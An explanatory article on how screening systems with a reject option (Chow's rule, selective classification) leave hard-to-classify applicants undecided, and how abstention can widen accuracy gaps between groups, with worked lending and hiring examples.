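# How screening systems that favour confident decisions exclude people who are hard to classify

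## What does it mean for a screening system to leave someone undecided?

Lenders, employers and insurers use statistical models to screen applicants. A screening model compares an applicant's record with those of earlier applicants to estimate, for example, the chance that a borrower will repay or that a driver will make a claim. The institution then uses the estimate to make a decision. For many applicants the estimate clearly favours one decision. For others it does not, but the system still has to handle them in some way. Machine learning researchers study this problem under the name selective classification, in which a model may decline to decide a case. Older work calls it classification with a reject option, where "reject" means discarding the prediction, not turning down the applicant.

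Suppose a lender's system approves loan applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is above 0.8, declines those below 0.2 and refers everyone in between to a member of staff. An applicant with an estimate of 0.6 will probably repay, but that prediction is wrong for four in ten people with her score, so the system abstains, meaning that it makes no decision. What happens next is called the fallback. An analyst may read her bank statements and approve the loan, or the lender may ask for payslips, offer a smaller sum at a higher rate, or leave the file in a queue until she goes elsewhere. An abstention is different from a refusal, but some fallbacks end in one. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes the hopeful version, in which a human analyst reviews borderline loan cases and fewer people with atypical profiles are unjustly denied.

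*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual mechanism, in which the model attaches a confidence to each prediction and abstains when that confidence falls below a threshold. With two possible outcomes, the simplest measure of confidence is the probability of the likelier one. (The paper uses a logarithm of the odds, which ranks cases in the same order.) By the simpler measure, confidence is 0.6 for the loan applicant and 0.9 for someone with only a 0.1 chance of repaying, so high confidence can mean that default is likely. The cases below the threshold make up the uncertain region. Undecided applicants are the people in that region and those the system cannot score at all.

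### Where the threshold comes from

The lender could have picked 0.8 out of the air, but there is a standard way to derive it. Chow's rule takes its name from C. K. Chow, whose paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best possible rule for trading errors against abstentions. Let a wrong decision cost 1, a right decision cost nothing and an abstention cost d. Write m for the probability of the likelier outcome. A system that decides the case goes with the likelier outcome and is wrong with probability 1 − m, so deciding costs 1 − m on average. Abstaining costs d. Abstaining is the cheaper course when d is smaller than 1 − m, which rearranges to:

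**abstain when m < 1 − d**

With d = 0.2, the system abstains whenever the likelier outcome has a probability below 0.8, so every case between 0.2 and 0.8 stays undecided. For the applicant at 0.6, a decision has an expected cost of 0.4 and a referral costs 0.2, so the lender refers her. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, use the same value of d and point out that a precise probability is unnecessary outside this range, since 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to approval. They also keep the cost of abstaining below 0.5. When there are two outcomes, the likelier one has a probability of at least 0.5, so a decision never costs more than 0.5 on average, and a lender whose referrals cost more than that would never make one. Lowering the cost of a referral widens the undecided range, and at a cost of 0.05 the lender would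 leave everyone between 0.05 and 0.95 undecided.

A bad loan and a good customer turned away seldom cost a lender the same amount. Suppose the bad loan costs 5, the lost customer costs 1 and a referral still costs 0.2. Approving someone whose chance of repaying is p costs 5(1 − p) on average, and declining them costs p. Approval costs less than referral only when p is above 0.96, while declining costs less than referral when p is below 0.2, as before. The uncertain region therefore grows from 0.2–0.8 to 0.2–0.96, and the people added to it would probably have repaid.

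The size of the cost d depends on whose losses it includes. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, call it the "operational review cost", which is how the literature normally treats it. Their loss function includes a cost for each of the two kinds of error and a cost for review, but it leaves out what the applicant loses by waiting, such as a flat that goes to someone else while her file is in a queue. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost vary from case to case, so a lender could in principle include the applicant's losses too.

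Chow's rule also assumes that a competent person reviews each referred case. Singh and colleagues allow for mistakes by the reviewer. If an analyst decides one referred case in ten wrongly, and errors again cost 1, a referral costs 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 and the uncertain region shrinks to 0.3–0.7. They also derive the highest review cost at which referral is still worthwhile, by dividing the saving in expected error costs by the share of cases referred. In tests on 15 datasets, including one of 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card clients, their form of abstention lowered expected costs under realistic review budgets. These savings go to the institution and are calculated from costs that the institution sets.

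### Coverage and selective accuracy

Coverage is the share of cases that a selective system decides, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. An invented pool of 1,000 loan applicants shows how one falls as the other rises. The rows run from the most confident predictions to the least, and the last two columns give the result if the system decides that row and every row above it.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants | Confidence | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
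|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 0.95 | 40% | 95.0% |
| 0.10 | 100 | 0.90 | 50% | 94.0% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 0.85 | 70% | 91.4% |
| 0.70 | 200 | 0.70 | 90% | 86.7% |
| 0.60 | 100 | 0.60 | 100% | 84.0% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the accuracy-coverage curve. A lender with d = 0.2 stops after the third row and can report an accuracy of 91.4 per cent instead of 84 per cent from the same model. The figure is higher only because the lender has left 300 people out of the calculation, 200 of whom would have repaid.

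The curve slopes this way only if the more confident predictions are right more often. That is usually true across a whole population, but Jones and colleagues found groups for which accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

Some institutions would rather not assign a penalty to abstention. They can instead set a ceiling on the error rate and decide as many cases as it allows, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls the bounded-improvement model. With a ceiling of 10 per cent, the lender in the table could decide the first 700 cases and only 50 of the next 200. Very strict ceilings can leave many more people undecided. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) proved that for some populations, linear classifiers, which draw a straight boundary between the two classes, can guarantee zero errors only by abstaining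 on everybody.

### When the probability is wrong, and when it rests on very little

This arithmetic assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 60 in 100 applicants given a 0.6 probability of repaying go on to repay. Suppose instead that 85 per cent of them repay. Approving them would have an expected loss of 0.15, less than the 0.2 for a referral, yet Chow's rule would still refer every one. If the model is overconfident, the system makes the opposite mistake and decides cases it should have referred. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for the different classes.

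Correcting the probabilities afterwards has a limited effect on who is left undecided. Rabanser points out that the common corrections stretch or squeeze the scores but keep their order. They can move people across a fixed threshold, but if the lender holds coverage constant, the same people stay at the bottom of the confidence ranking. Rabanser also shows that an operator can deliberately lower a model's confidence for a chosen group while keeping its overall accuracy high, and then deny those people service by citing uncertainty. A calibration check can reveal this, because predictions about the targeted group come true more often than the stated confidence implies.

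A calibrated score can still be a poor estimate of an individual's real chance. If half the people who score 0.6 have a real chance of 0.95 and the other half have a real chance of 0.25, the average is 0.6 and the model is perfectly calibrated, but the score is off by 0.35 for every one of them.

Two applicants can have the same estimated chance of repaying a loan but different kinds of uncertainty behind it. Suppose the lender has seen 5,000 earlier borrowers with records just like the first applicant's, and 3,000 of them repaid. The estimate is 0.6, and more records of the same sort would barely change it. The remaining uncertainty is called aleatoric, and it exists because people with this record sometimes repay and sometimes do not. The second applicant has an unusual record, and the lender has seen only five people like him, three of whom repaid. The estimate is again 0.6, but a standard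 95 per cent interval for the true repayment rate runs from about 0.15 to 0.95. This uncertainty is called epistemic, and it comes from having too little data.

Chow's rule uses only the estimate, so it treats the two applicants alike, although they need different kinds of information. For the second applicant, data on more cases like his would settle whether he is likely to repay. The first applicant needs the lender to ask a new question, perhaps about her rent payments, that might separate the people who repay from those who do not. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) notes that an outcome can look random because the model's inputs leave something out. How much of the doubt counts as aleatoric therefore depends partly on what the institution chose to collect.

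Hendrickx and colleagues divide abstentions slightly differently. Ambiguity rejection covers regions where the model cannot recover the relation between record and outcome, either because the outcomes overlap or because the model has the wrong form to capture it. Novelty rejection covers cases too unlike anything in the training data. Most ordinary classifiers, including logistic regression, support only ambiguity rejection, because they estimate the chance of an outcome given a record and carry no information about how common such records are. Abstaining when confidence is low therefore does not guarantee that people with unusual records won't be misjudged. The second applicant might just as easily have received a 0.97 or a 0.03, and the system would not have abstained.

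Who goes to review depends on which of the two kinds of uncertainty the system uses. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) compared ten rules for choosing which cases to defer. At 80 per cent coverage, a rule based on total uncertainty deferred 42.1 per cent of the cases from the rare classes that mattered most. A rule based on epistemic uncertainty about those classes missed fewer of these cases, with slightly lower overall accuracy. In screening, epistemic uncertainty is greatest for people with few similar people in the data. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that confidence-based abstention affects small subgroups unevenly.

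### Four ways to favour the confident case

The referring lender has an explicit abstention band. Applicants who score above it get a yes, those below it get a no, and those within it go to a fallback. In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) tested the same design in hiring, using a language model that scored interview answers from 1 to 4 on each of three criteria. An average of 3.0 or more meant advance, 1.5 or less meant do not advance, and anything in between meant defer. Of the four designs, only this one is abstention in the strict sense, because none of the others produces an output that is neither yes nor no.

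Many screening systems have no undecided category. Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues, some of whom worked at the lender Crédit Agricole Consumer Finance, describe the usual process in *Réintégration des refusés en Credit Scoring* (2019). The lender computes a score, compares it with a cut-off and rejects anyone below it. The simulated decision engine in *Credit acceptance process strategy case studies* (2014) can also only accept or reject. With the costs used earlier, 5 for a bad loan and 1 for a lost customer, the best single cut-off is a repayment probability of 5/(5 + 1), or about 0.83. The applicant at 0.6 is therefore refused, as is someone at 0.05. Coverage is 100 per cent because the system never abstains, but it handles uncertainty about her by refusing her. She will probably repay, but the refusal is rational given the lender's costs.

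A system can also rank people by a cautious lower estimate, such as the bottom of the interval around each score. The applicant with 5,000 predecessors then ranks at about 0.59, and the one with five predecessors ranks at 0.15, below people who are confidently predicted to be more likely to default than repay. The second applicant is penalised only for epistemic uncertainty. The system is not abstaining, because everyone receives a rank, but in the final list a person ranked low only because of missing data looks the same as a person with a bad record.

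A short list can exclude people who are hard to classify without using any confidence threshold. An employer with 200 applicants and ten interview places takes the ten with the highest scores. A model with little information about a person tends to score them near the average, since that guess has the smallest expected error, and people near the average do not make the top ten. (A cruder model, which does not pull thin evidence towards the average, will sometimes put such a person at the top by luck.) *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes abstention inside ranked decision systems from ordinary abstention, where the system simply does not answer. A bare top-ten list involves neither, so the other 190 applicants have all received a decision, even if nobody tells them.

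An applicant can end up in the same position without any model being unsure of her. A lender may require two years of credit history, or an employer may discard every CV with a gap of more than six months. Hendrickx and colleagues describe the technical version, a separate filter that decides which cases reach the model. The model might have given the discarded applicant a 0.95, but it never receives her record. The filter abstains if it sends her to a member of staff, and refuses her if it removes her from the process.

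If the lender holds no data on a person, the system can't estimate a probability, so it has no confidence level to compare with a threshold. It may then wrongly count the missing record against them. Alsayed's interview test avoids this by treating an answer that fails to demonstrate a skill as insufficient evidence. Only an explicit account of poor practice counts against the candidate.

### From printed characters to job interviews

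Chow's first paper on the subject, in 1957, dealt with machines that read printed characters. Worn type and electrical noise made some characters hard to recognise. A rejected character took some of the operator's time but had no interests, so a single number, d, could represent the full penalty for abstaining. People have since applied the formula in settings where a single number is not enough.

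El-Yaniv and Wiener named the field selective classification in 2010 and centred it on the trade-off between coverage and error. Chow had treated the probabilities as fully known, which leaves only aleatoric uncertainty. El-Yaniv and Wiener instead assumed that a perfect rule exists but the learner has seen too few examples to identify it, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. Their strategy was to keep every rule that fits the data and decide a case only when all of those rules agree. Decisions about real applicants involve both kinds of uncertainty. El-Yaniv and Wiener also had in mind applications that "can afford partial coverage", but in lending, leaving cases undecided is often harder on the applicants left out than on the lender.

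*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) brought the method to deep learning. The user sets an acceptable error rate, and the system abstains often enough to stay within it with high probability. A 2021 survey by Hendrickx and colleagues still found few published applications, most of them medical. More recent work concerns language models. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), for example, studies abstention during a model's reasoning. Developers can apply a confidence threshold to an unchanged model or train the model to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent advantage of training comes largely from better answers and much less from better decisions about when to abstain.

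Alsayed's interview test shows how much the abstention rule matters in screening. On 216 synthetic answers, the simple score band decided 71.3 per cent of cases and disagreed with the reference judgments in 1.95 per cent of those. A version that sorted the evidence for each criterion into positive, negative and insufficient decided 92.6 per cent, with 4.5 per cent disagreement. Deciding more cases is not obviously better here, since a third of the answers were written to withhold the information needed for a judgment. Alsayed then added a stability check, which deferred a case unless the system reached the same decision on three rewordings of the answer. The check deferred eleven more decisions, ten of which had agreed with the reference. The reference judgments came from AI-assisted annotation, so none of these figures measures how well real candidates would do in a job.

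## Who ends up in the uncertain region?

Some causes of uncertainty mostly affect small groups and others people with unremarkable files, so it helps to consider each cause with particular people in mind.

### Rare records, broken records and ordinary ones

An oyster farmer applies for a loan from a lender whose three previous oyster farmers all repaid. A standard estimate of her chance of repaying adds one imaginary repayment and one imaginary default to the record, which gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8. If the previous 100 teachers all repaid, the same method gives a new teacher 101/102, or about 0.99. If the lender approves only applicants with estimates above 0.8, it approves the teacher and refers the farmer, although no oyster farmer in its records has defaulted. Three cases are weak evidence, so the caution is reasonable.

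Many models would not treat the oyster farmers as a separate group. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* points out that regularisation, the usual penalty on complicated models, merges small groups into larger ones. This improves accuracy on average but discards what the data show about the small group. The farmer may then get the score for self-employed people in general, and if the model is confident about that larger group, it will decide her case and may misjudge her.

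A person can also be rare even if each of their features is common. Many people are over 60, have a degree, work part-time or do manual jobs, but few fit all four descriptions. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* grouped the 45,222 people in the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for predicting high incomes, by ten coarse features. Among the non-white people, 37 per cent shared their exact combination with at most 24 others, compared with 9 per cent of the white people. Part of that gap comes from the method, because race was one of the ten features and separating people by race always puts the minority in smaller groups.

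Missing and mismatched records affect a lender's model differently. A recent migrant may have paid a mortgage for ten years in another country, but if the credit bureau (the company that keeps borrowing records) where she now lives has no file on her, the lender has nothing to base an estimate on. A woman who changed her name when she married may have a file under each name. If the bureau finds only the newer one, the model scores eight months of history instead of twelve years, so it is unsure about her and will probably place her near the average. If the bureau attaches a namesake's default to her file, the lender may instead refuse her with high confidence. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that past discrimination and under-representation in lending data can leave some groups with noisier or less complete credit histories.

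Other people are hard to classify even though the data contain many people like them. COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants, includes 126 non-white men aged 25 to 45 who were charged with misdemeanour battery and had one to five earlier offences and no juvenile record. Their recorded details are identical, yet 45 per cent reoffended within two years and the rest did not. Making the same prediction for all 126 would therefore be wrong for roughly half. By the test in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, the evidence firmly ruled out both possible predictions for about 10 per cent of the people in COMPAS and 50 per cent of those in the Adult dataset.

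People in the uncertain region tend to have common combinations of features. Half of the people in the Adult dataset fell in this region, and they shared just 63 combinations, averaging about 360 people each, compared with an average of 33 across the whole dataset. Some of the uncertainty may come from the coarse features, since the study reduced age to three bands and education to two.

A group can also be in the uncertain region because the model's probabilities are wrong for that group. Suppose 1,000 applicants score 0.6 and exactly 600 repay, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. Of the 900 who are employees, 513 repay (57 per cent), while 87 of the 100 market traders do. A score that matched the traders' actual repayment rate would clear the 0.8 bar, but the lender refers them all. Sargeant and colleagues describe this as a correctable modelling failure rather than genuine uncertainty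 about the people concerned.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) adds two more causes. A model may be too simple to represent how a person's features interact, or an institution may use it in a place or period unlike the one its training data came from. Cen and Raghavan argue that exceptions to a rule would be fairly easy to predict and handle if they were only the people who are scarce in the data.

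### When one group's measurements are noisier

Sometimes an institution has a complete record for everyone but judges some records less accurately than others. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of admissions staff who can judge applicants from their own country's schools more accurately than applicants from abroad. Suppose true quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among both home and foreign applicants. The assessor sees a mark, which is the true quality plus a random error. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for home applicants and 1.5 for foreign ones.

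A sensible assessor discounts a noisy mark. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set out the formula for employers who test job applicants:

**estimate = (1 − r) × group average + r × mark**

The reliability of the mark, r, is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences in quality. It is 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8 for home applicants and 1/(1 + 1.5²), or about 0.31, for foreign applicants. If the group average is 0, a mark of 2 becomes an estimate of 1.6 for a home applicant and 0.62 for a foreign one. The standard deviation of the estimates is the square root of r, which is 0.89 for home applicants and 0.55 for foreign ones, so foreign applicants' estimates vary less around the average. The first two columns of results below follow from these figures if quality and error are both normally distributed. The last two columns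 show the results if the assessor uses the raw marks instead.

| Rule | Home, discounted | Foreign, discounted | Home, raw marks | Foreign, raw marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer everyone between −0.5 and 0.5 | 42% | 63% | 35% | 22% |
| Accept only those above 1 | 13% | 4% | 19% | 29% |
| Accept everyone above −1 | 87% | 96% | 81% | 71% |

When the assessor discounts the marks, noise leaves far more foreign applicants undecided. The effect on acceptance depends on the cutoff. If only applicants with estimates above 1 are accepted, a foreign applicant whose true quality is 1.5 has a 12 per cent chance of getting in, compared with 69 per cent for a home applicant of the same quality. If the cutoff is −1, so that only people who look clearly bad are rejected, foreign applicants benefit because their estimates bunch near the middle. One with a true quality of −1.5 gets through 88 per cent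 of the time, compared with 31 per cent for a home applicant. An employer filling a few posts and a lender that approves nearly everyone could therefore use the same estimates, yet the employer would put hard-to-read applicants at a disadvantage and the lender would favour them.

The pattern reverses when the assessor takes the marks at face value. Emelianov and colleagues prove that the noisier group is then over-represented when the institution selects fewer than half of the applicants, and under-represented when it selects more than half. Fewer foreign applicants are undecided, because large errors push their marks towards the extremes. The selection is also worse, since with a bar of 1 the accepted foreign applicants have an average true quality of about 0.66, compared with 1.29 for the accepted home applicants. This is why requiring equal selection rates raises the average quality of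 the people selected in Emelianov and colleagues' model.

Economists call it statistical discrimination when an employer with no dislike of a group treats its members differently because membership carries information. Aigner and Cain took the model from a 1972 article by Edmund Phelps, but doubted that it explained much of the pay gap between black and white workers. In Phelps's main version, the test was more reliable for black workers. Aigner and Cain found this implausible because the Scholastic Aptitude Test had predicted college grades less well for black students than for white students.

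Aigner and Cain's deeper objection is that noisier estimates need not lower a group's average pay. Suppose an employer hires everybody and pays each worker according to the estimate. In the noisier group, the best workers earn less than they are worth and the weakest earn more, and the two errors cancel out. Groups with the same average ability receive the same average pay, so by their definition the employer has not discriminated against either group.

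The errors stop cancelling once the employer turns some people away, because a rejected applicant earns nothing from that employer. *Biased Screening and Discrimination in the Labor Market* (Borjas and Goldberg, 1978) changed the model so that firms hire only applicants who pass the test. In one example, four white and four black people apply, and two in each group are qualified. The test is right about all the white applicants but no better than chance for the black applicants. Two people from each group pass, so comparing pass rates would reveal no problem, but one of the two qualified black applicants fails and an unqualified one passes. The firm then pays its black employees less because they are, on average, less productive than its white employees.

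Bradford Cornell and Ivo Welch extended the argument in 1996 to employers who choose the best candidate from a pool. An employer who judges people from her own background more accurately will tend to hire one of them, because a very high estimate requires precise evidence. In the admissions example, about 127 in 10,000 home applicants receive a discounted estimate above 2, compared with about 2 in 10,000 foreign applicants.

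### Equally accurate models that disagree

Some people are undecided, or should be, because the model's prediction for them depends on chance in the choice of training data. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) drew 100 random samples from the COMPAS training data and fitted the same kind of model to each. They compared the predictions for two defendants and found that all 100 models predicted the first would reoffend, while half predicted the second would. An institution normally uses a single model, so the second defendant's result depends on which sample was used to train it, and the model's yes or no doesn't show this.

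Self-consistency is the chance that two models trained in the same way on different samples agree about a person. If B models divide into B₀ that predict no and B₁ that predict yes, it equals 1 − 2B₀B₁/(B(B − 1)). It is 1 when every model agrees and about 0.5 when they split evenly. An 82–18 split gives roughly 0.7. With 101 random forests (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on COMPAS, about half of the defendants fell below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter the prediction was close to a coin toss. Self-consistency doesn't depend on what actually happened to the person, so the models can all agree and still be wrong.

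Cooper and colleagues then let the models vote, and had the combined system abstain when self-consistency was below 0.75. With 101 models, that means abstaining unless at least 87 agree. In almost every dataset, differences in error rates between groups shrank to a few percentage points or disappeared, even though the researchers used no method designed to make predictions fairer. Each group's error rate had varied widely between the individual models, so they concluded that many published findings of unfairness rest on too few models. According to *Same Model, Different People* (2026), later work by Ganesh and colleagues also found that fairness measures vary substantially between training runs.

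The evidence on who gets arbitrary predictions is similar. In COMPAS, the distribution of self-consistency was almost identical across racial groups. In an older version of the Adult data, however, men received more arbitrary predictions than women, and therefore more abstentions. Averaging the models in batches before the vote removed more than three-quarters of that gap. The paper describes unequal abstention rates as uncommon in practice.

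That finding deserves weight because it comes from several million trained models and includes mortgage datasets with hundreds of thousands of records. But the small gaps in error rates were measured only among people the system made decisions about, and with random forests almost half of the people in COMPAS would have fallen below the 0.75 threshold and been left out. The comparisons also divide people into two large groups at a time, such as men and women, so a subgroup of a few dozen people with wildly inconsistent predictions would hardly change the figures for either group.

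More recent studies suggest that the amount of arbitrariness depends heavily on the setting. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 similarly accurate models for predicting reoffending from Catalan prison records. Nearly 70 per cent of the people in the test set got the same prediction from all 78, and two models picked at random gave a person the same prediction 91 per cent of the time, even though the models weighted the same features quite differently. Predictions differed mostly for people close to the cut-off, whom an ordinary confidence threshold would also flag as uncertain.

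All 78 models had to satisfy extra conditions. For instance, a sign of rehabilitation could never raise a person's risk score, and error rates had to be similar across groups. Singh and Castillo think these conditions may have limited how much the models could disagree. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites research in which group fairness rules instead made predictions for individuals more arbitrary. Better models may help in either case. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that in medicine, larger models that improved accuracy also produced fewer conflicting predictions. But *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of this literature, describes some arbitrariness as unavoidable when a model learns from limited information.

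Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. Compared with a standard model of the same type, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as reoffenders from 43 to 28 per cent, but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17 to 31 per cent. A lender that used this rule would approve anyone whom at least one of its equally good models would approve, but more of its borrowers would default.

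### Do protected groups capture the people concerned?

Discrimination law protects people by characteristics such as sex, race and age. If uncertainty were concentrated in groups defined by these characteristics, an institution could find most of the applicants its system leaves undecided by comparing abstention rates between groups. The evidence for this pattern is mixed, and one of the clearest counterexamples comes from education.

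Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Defer*, studied three models that predict whether a student will answer the next mathematics question correctly. They ran each model 100 times with random parts switched off, measured how much its predictions varied, and had it abstain on the 20 per cent of predictions that varied most. Abstention rates for female students, male students and those of unspecified gender were all between 19 and 22 per cent. The rates differed more by school year, from 15 to 18 per cent for Years 5 to 8 to 22 to 29 per cent for Years 9 to 11.

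Mitton and colleagues attribute the rise to harder questions in the later years. That explanation seems to conflict with their finding that the models' average uncertainty was lower on harder questions, because the models could confidently predict failure. The explanation and the finding may both be true, since the finding uses a different measure of uncertainty from the one that triggered abstention. Confident predictions of failure might also explain why the weakest quarter of students had the lowest abstention rate, at 16 to 17 per cent. Mitton and colleagues count this as evidence of fairness, since the system does not hand weak students to teachers by default. In a screening system, though, a low abstention rate for a group could mean that the model confidently rejects members of that group.

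In the study, question difficulty, student ability, how ambiguous the outcome was and whether the student had met the topic before together accounted for at most 23 per cent of the variation in the models' epistemic uncertainty, even with a flexible method. The rest depended on how each model had represented a particular student's sequence of answers. Some of that may be due to chance in training, since each model was trained only once. A teacher who knew all four factors still could not have predicted very well when a model would be unsure about a student.

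The same is probably true of many loan and job applicants. Non-white people in the Adult dataset were four times as likely as white people to have a rare combination of features, and a comparison by race would show this. A comparison by national origin might find the recent migrants. The 63-year-old graduate in a part-time manual job and the woman with two credit files would be much harder to find, and comparing groups cannot identify the defendant on whom 100 models split evenly. To find him, someone has to train the other models and look at his case.

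Cen and Raghavan argue that in most cases nobody can know in advance who the exceptions to a rule are, since a decision-maker who could identify them would already have corrected the rule. They also worry that when many employers use the same popular algorithm, it can reject the same applicant every time, whereas if each employer read applications in its own way, someone whose CV put off one might still appeal to another. The rejected applicant may not belong to any group that would give her a reason to suspect this is happening.

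## Does abstaining improve decisions equally for every group?

When a lender raises its confidence threshold, it usually makes fewer mistakes in the cases it still decides, but not every group benefits equally. When Jones and colleagues tested how abstaining affects different groups in 2020, the group with the lowest accuracy usually gained less than the others, and sometimes its accuracy fell. On the Stanford AI Lab blog, they explain why one might hope this group would gain the most. It has more than its share of the wrong predictions, so a system that abstains mainly on wrong predictions should remove more of its errors.

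### Five datasets with a misleading cue

In one of the five datasets, the model had to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) from chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have fluid but no drain, and who may still need a diagnosis. The other four datasets contain similar misleading cues.

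| Dataset | Examples | What the model predicts | Misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 202,599 photographs of celebrities | Blond hair or not | Gender |
| CivilComments | 448,000 online comments | Toxic or not | A mention of Christianity |
| Waterbirds | 11,788 photographs of birds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background |
| CheXpert-device | 156,848 chest X-rays | Pleural effusion or not | A drain or other support device |
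| MultiNLI | 412,349 pairs of sentences | How the second sentence relates to the first | Negation words |

Each combination of a correct answer and a cue forms a group, such as blond men or waterbirds photographed on land. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy when the model decides every case. This group was often a tiny part of the training data. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs in CelebA show blond men, and only 56 of 4,795 in Waterbirds show waterbirds on land.

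Jones and colleagues used two measures of confidence. One was the probability of the model's most likely answer. The other was Monte Carlo dropout, which measures how much the output varies across repeated runs and which Mitton and colleagues also used with their student models. With either measure, average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more.

Abstaining helped the worst-performing groups much less. On MultiNLI, cutting coverage from 100 to 50 per cent raised the worst group's accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent and the next-worst group's from 77 to 95 per cent, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy fell, so the model's more confident predictions about those people were more likely to be wrong. On the other three datasets, the worst group's accuracy rose at some levels of coverage and fell at others, and never gained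 more than ten points until very few predictions were left. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar or slightly worse results.

Jones and colleagues chose these datasets because earlier work had found misleading cues in them, and none contains applicants for loans, jobs or insurance. The results therefore show that abstaining can widen gaps between groups, but not how often it does so in screening. A lender's model could also rely on a misleading cue. For example, it might learn that people with long credit histories repay and then confidently misjudge careful borrowers with short ones.

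### How abstaining can lower a group's accuracy

Abstaining raises a group's accuracy only if the discarded predictions are wrong more often than the group's predictions overall. Suppose a model makes 60 correct and 40 wrong predictions about a group of 100 people, then abstains on 30 of the correct predictions and 10 of the wrong ones. That leaves 30 correct and 30 wrong, so accuracy drops from 60 to 50 per cent. Accuracy fell because only 25 per cent of the discarded predictions were wrong, compared with 40 per cent of all predictions about the group.

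Jones and colleagues use the margin to work out which predictions a system will discard. The margin is the model's confidence, made negative if the prediction is wrong. On their scale, confidence is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 0.69 for 0.8 and about 1.10 for 0.9. If the model gives a borrower a 0.9 chance of repaying, her margin is about 1.10 if she repays and about −1.10 if she defaults.

A lender that requires a probability of at least 0.8 abstains on every prediction with a margin between −0.69 and 0.69. Predictions with margins above that band are correct, and those with margins below it are mistakes. Raising the threshold widens the band in both directions. In the group of 100, abstaining removed half of the correct predictions but only a quarter of the mistakes, because the model made most of its mistakes with high confidence.

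Jones and colleagues proved a theorem about groups whose margins are spread symmetrically around their average and are left-log-concave. The second condition means that a plot of the logarithm of the share of margins below each point never bends upwards to the left of the average. The normal bell curve meets it, as do many other common distributions. For groups that meet both conditions, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if the model starts out right at least half the time, and otherwise falls steadily.

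Three invented groups illustrate the theorem. Their margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The system abstains on margins between −1 and 1, so it makes a decision only when the probability it assigns to its prediction is at least about 0.88.

| Average margin | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy after abstaining | Group coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
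| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The first group gains twelve points and the second gains eight, although the first had less room to improve. The third group loses eight points. CelebA's worst group resembles the third, because the model classified fewer than half of its members correctly before any abstention.

The theorem doesn't cover the group of 60 correct and 40 wrong predictions, because its margins are lopsided. The worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device had a milder version of the same problem. The models were right about them more than half the time, but the margins had a long tail of confident mistakes, and accuracy rose and then fell as the models abstained more.

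### Comparison with a system that treats groups alike

Even a group that gains from abstention may gain less than it should. To judge this, Jones and colleagues built a group-agnostic reference, a hypothetical system that makes as many correct and wrong predictions in total as the real one but spreads them without regard to group.

Suppose the group of 100 belongs to a population of 1,000, and the model is right about 740 of the other 900 people. It makes 800 correct predictions and 200 wrong ones overall. After abstaining, the real system keeps 640 of the correct predictions (80 per cent) and 80 of the wrong ones (40 per cent). The reference applies those two percentages to each group separately, so in the small group it keeps 48 of the 60 correct predictions and 16 of the 40 wrong ones, which gives an accuracy of 75 per cent.

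| | No abstention | Real system | Group-agnostic reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group's accuracy | 60% | 50% | 75% |
| Everyone else's accuracy | 82% | 92% | 90% |

Nobody could run the group-agnostic reference as a real system, because it requires knowing in advance which predictions are right. It is also a modest standard, since it leaves the small group 15 points behind. Jones and colleagues also compared the real systems with a more generous standard, the "Robin Hood" reference, which uses abstentions to close the gap between groups as far as possible. On all five datasets, the worst group did substantially worse under the real systems than under the group-agnostic reference, and far worse under that reference than under Robin Hood.

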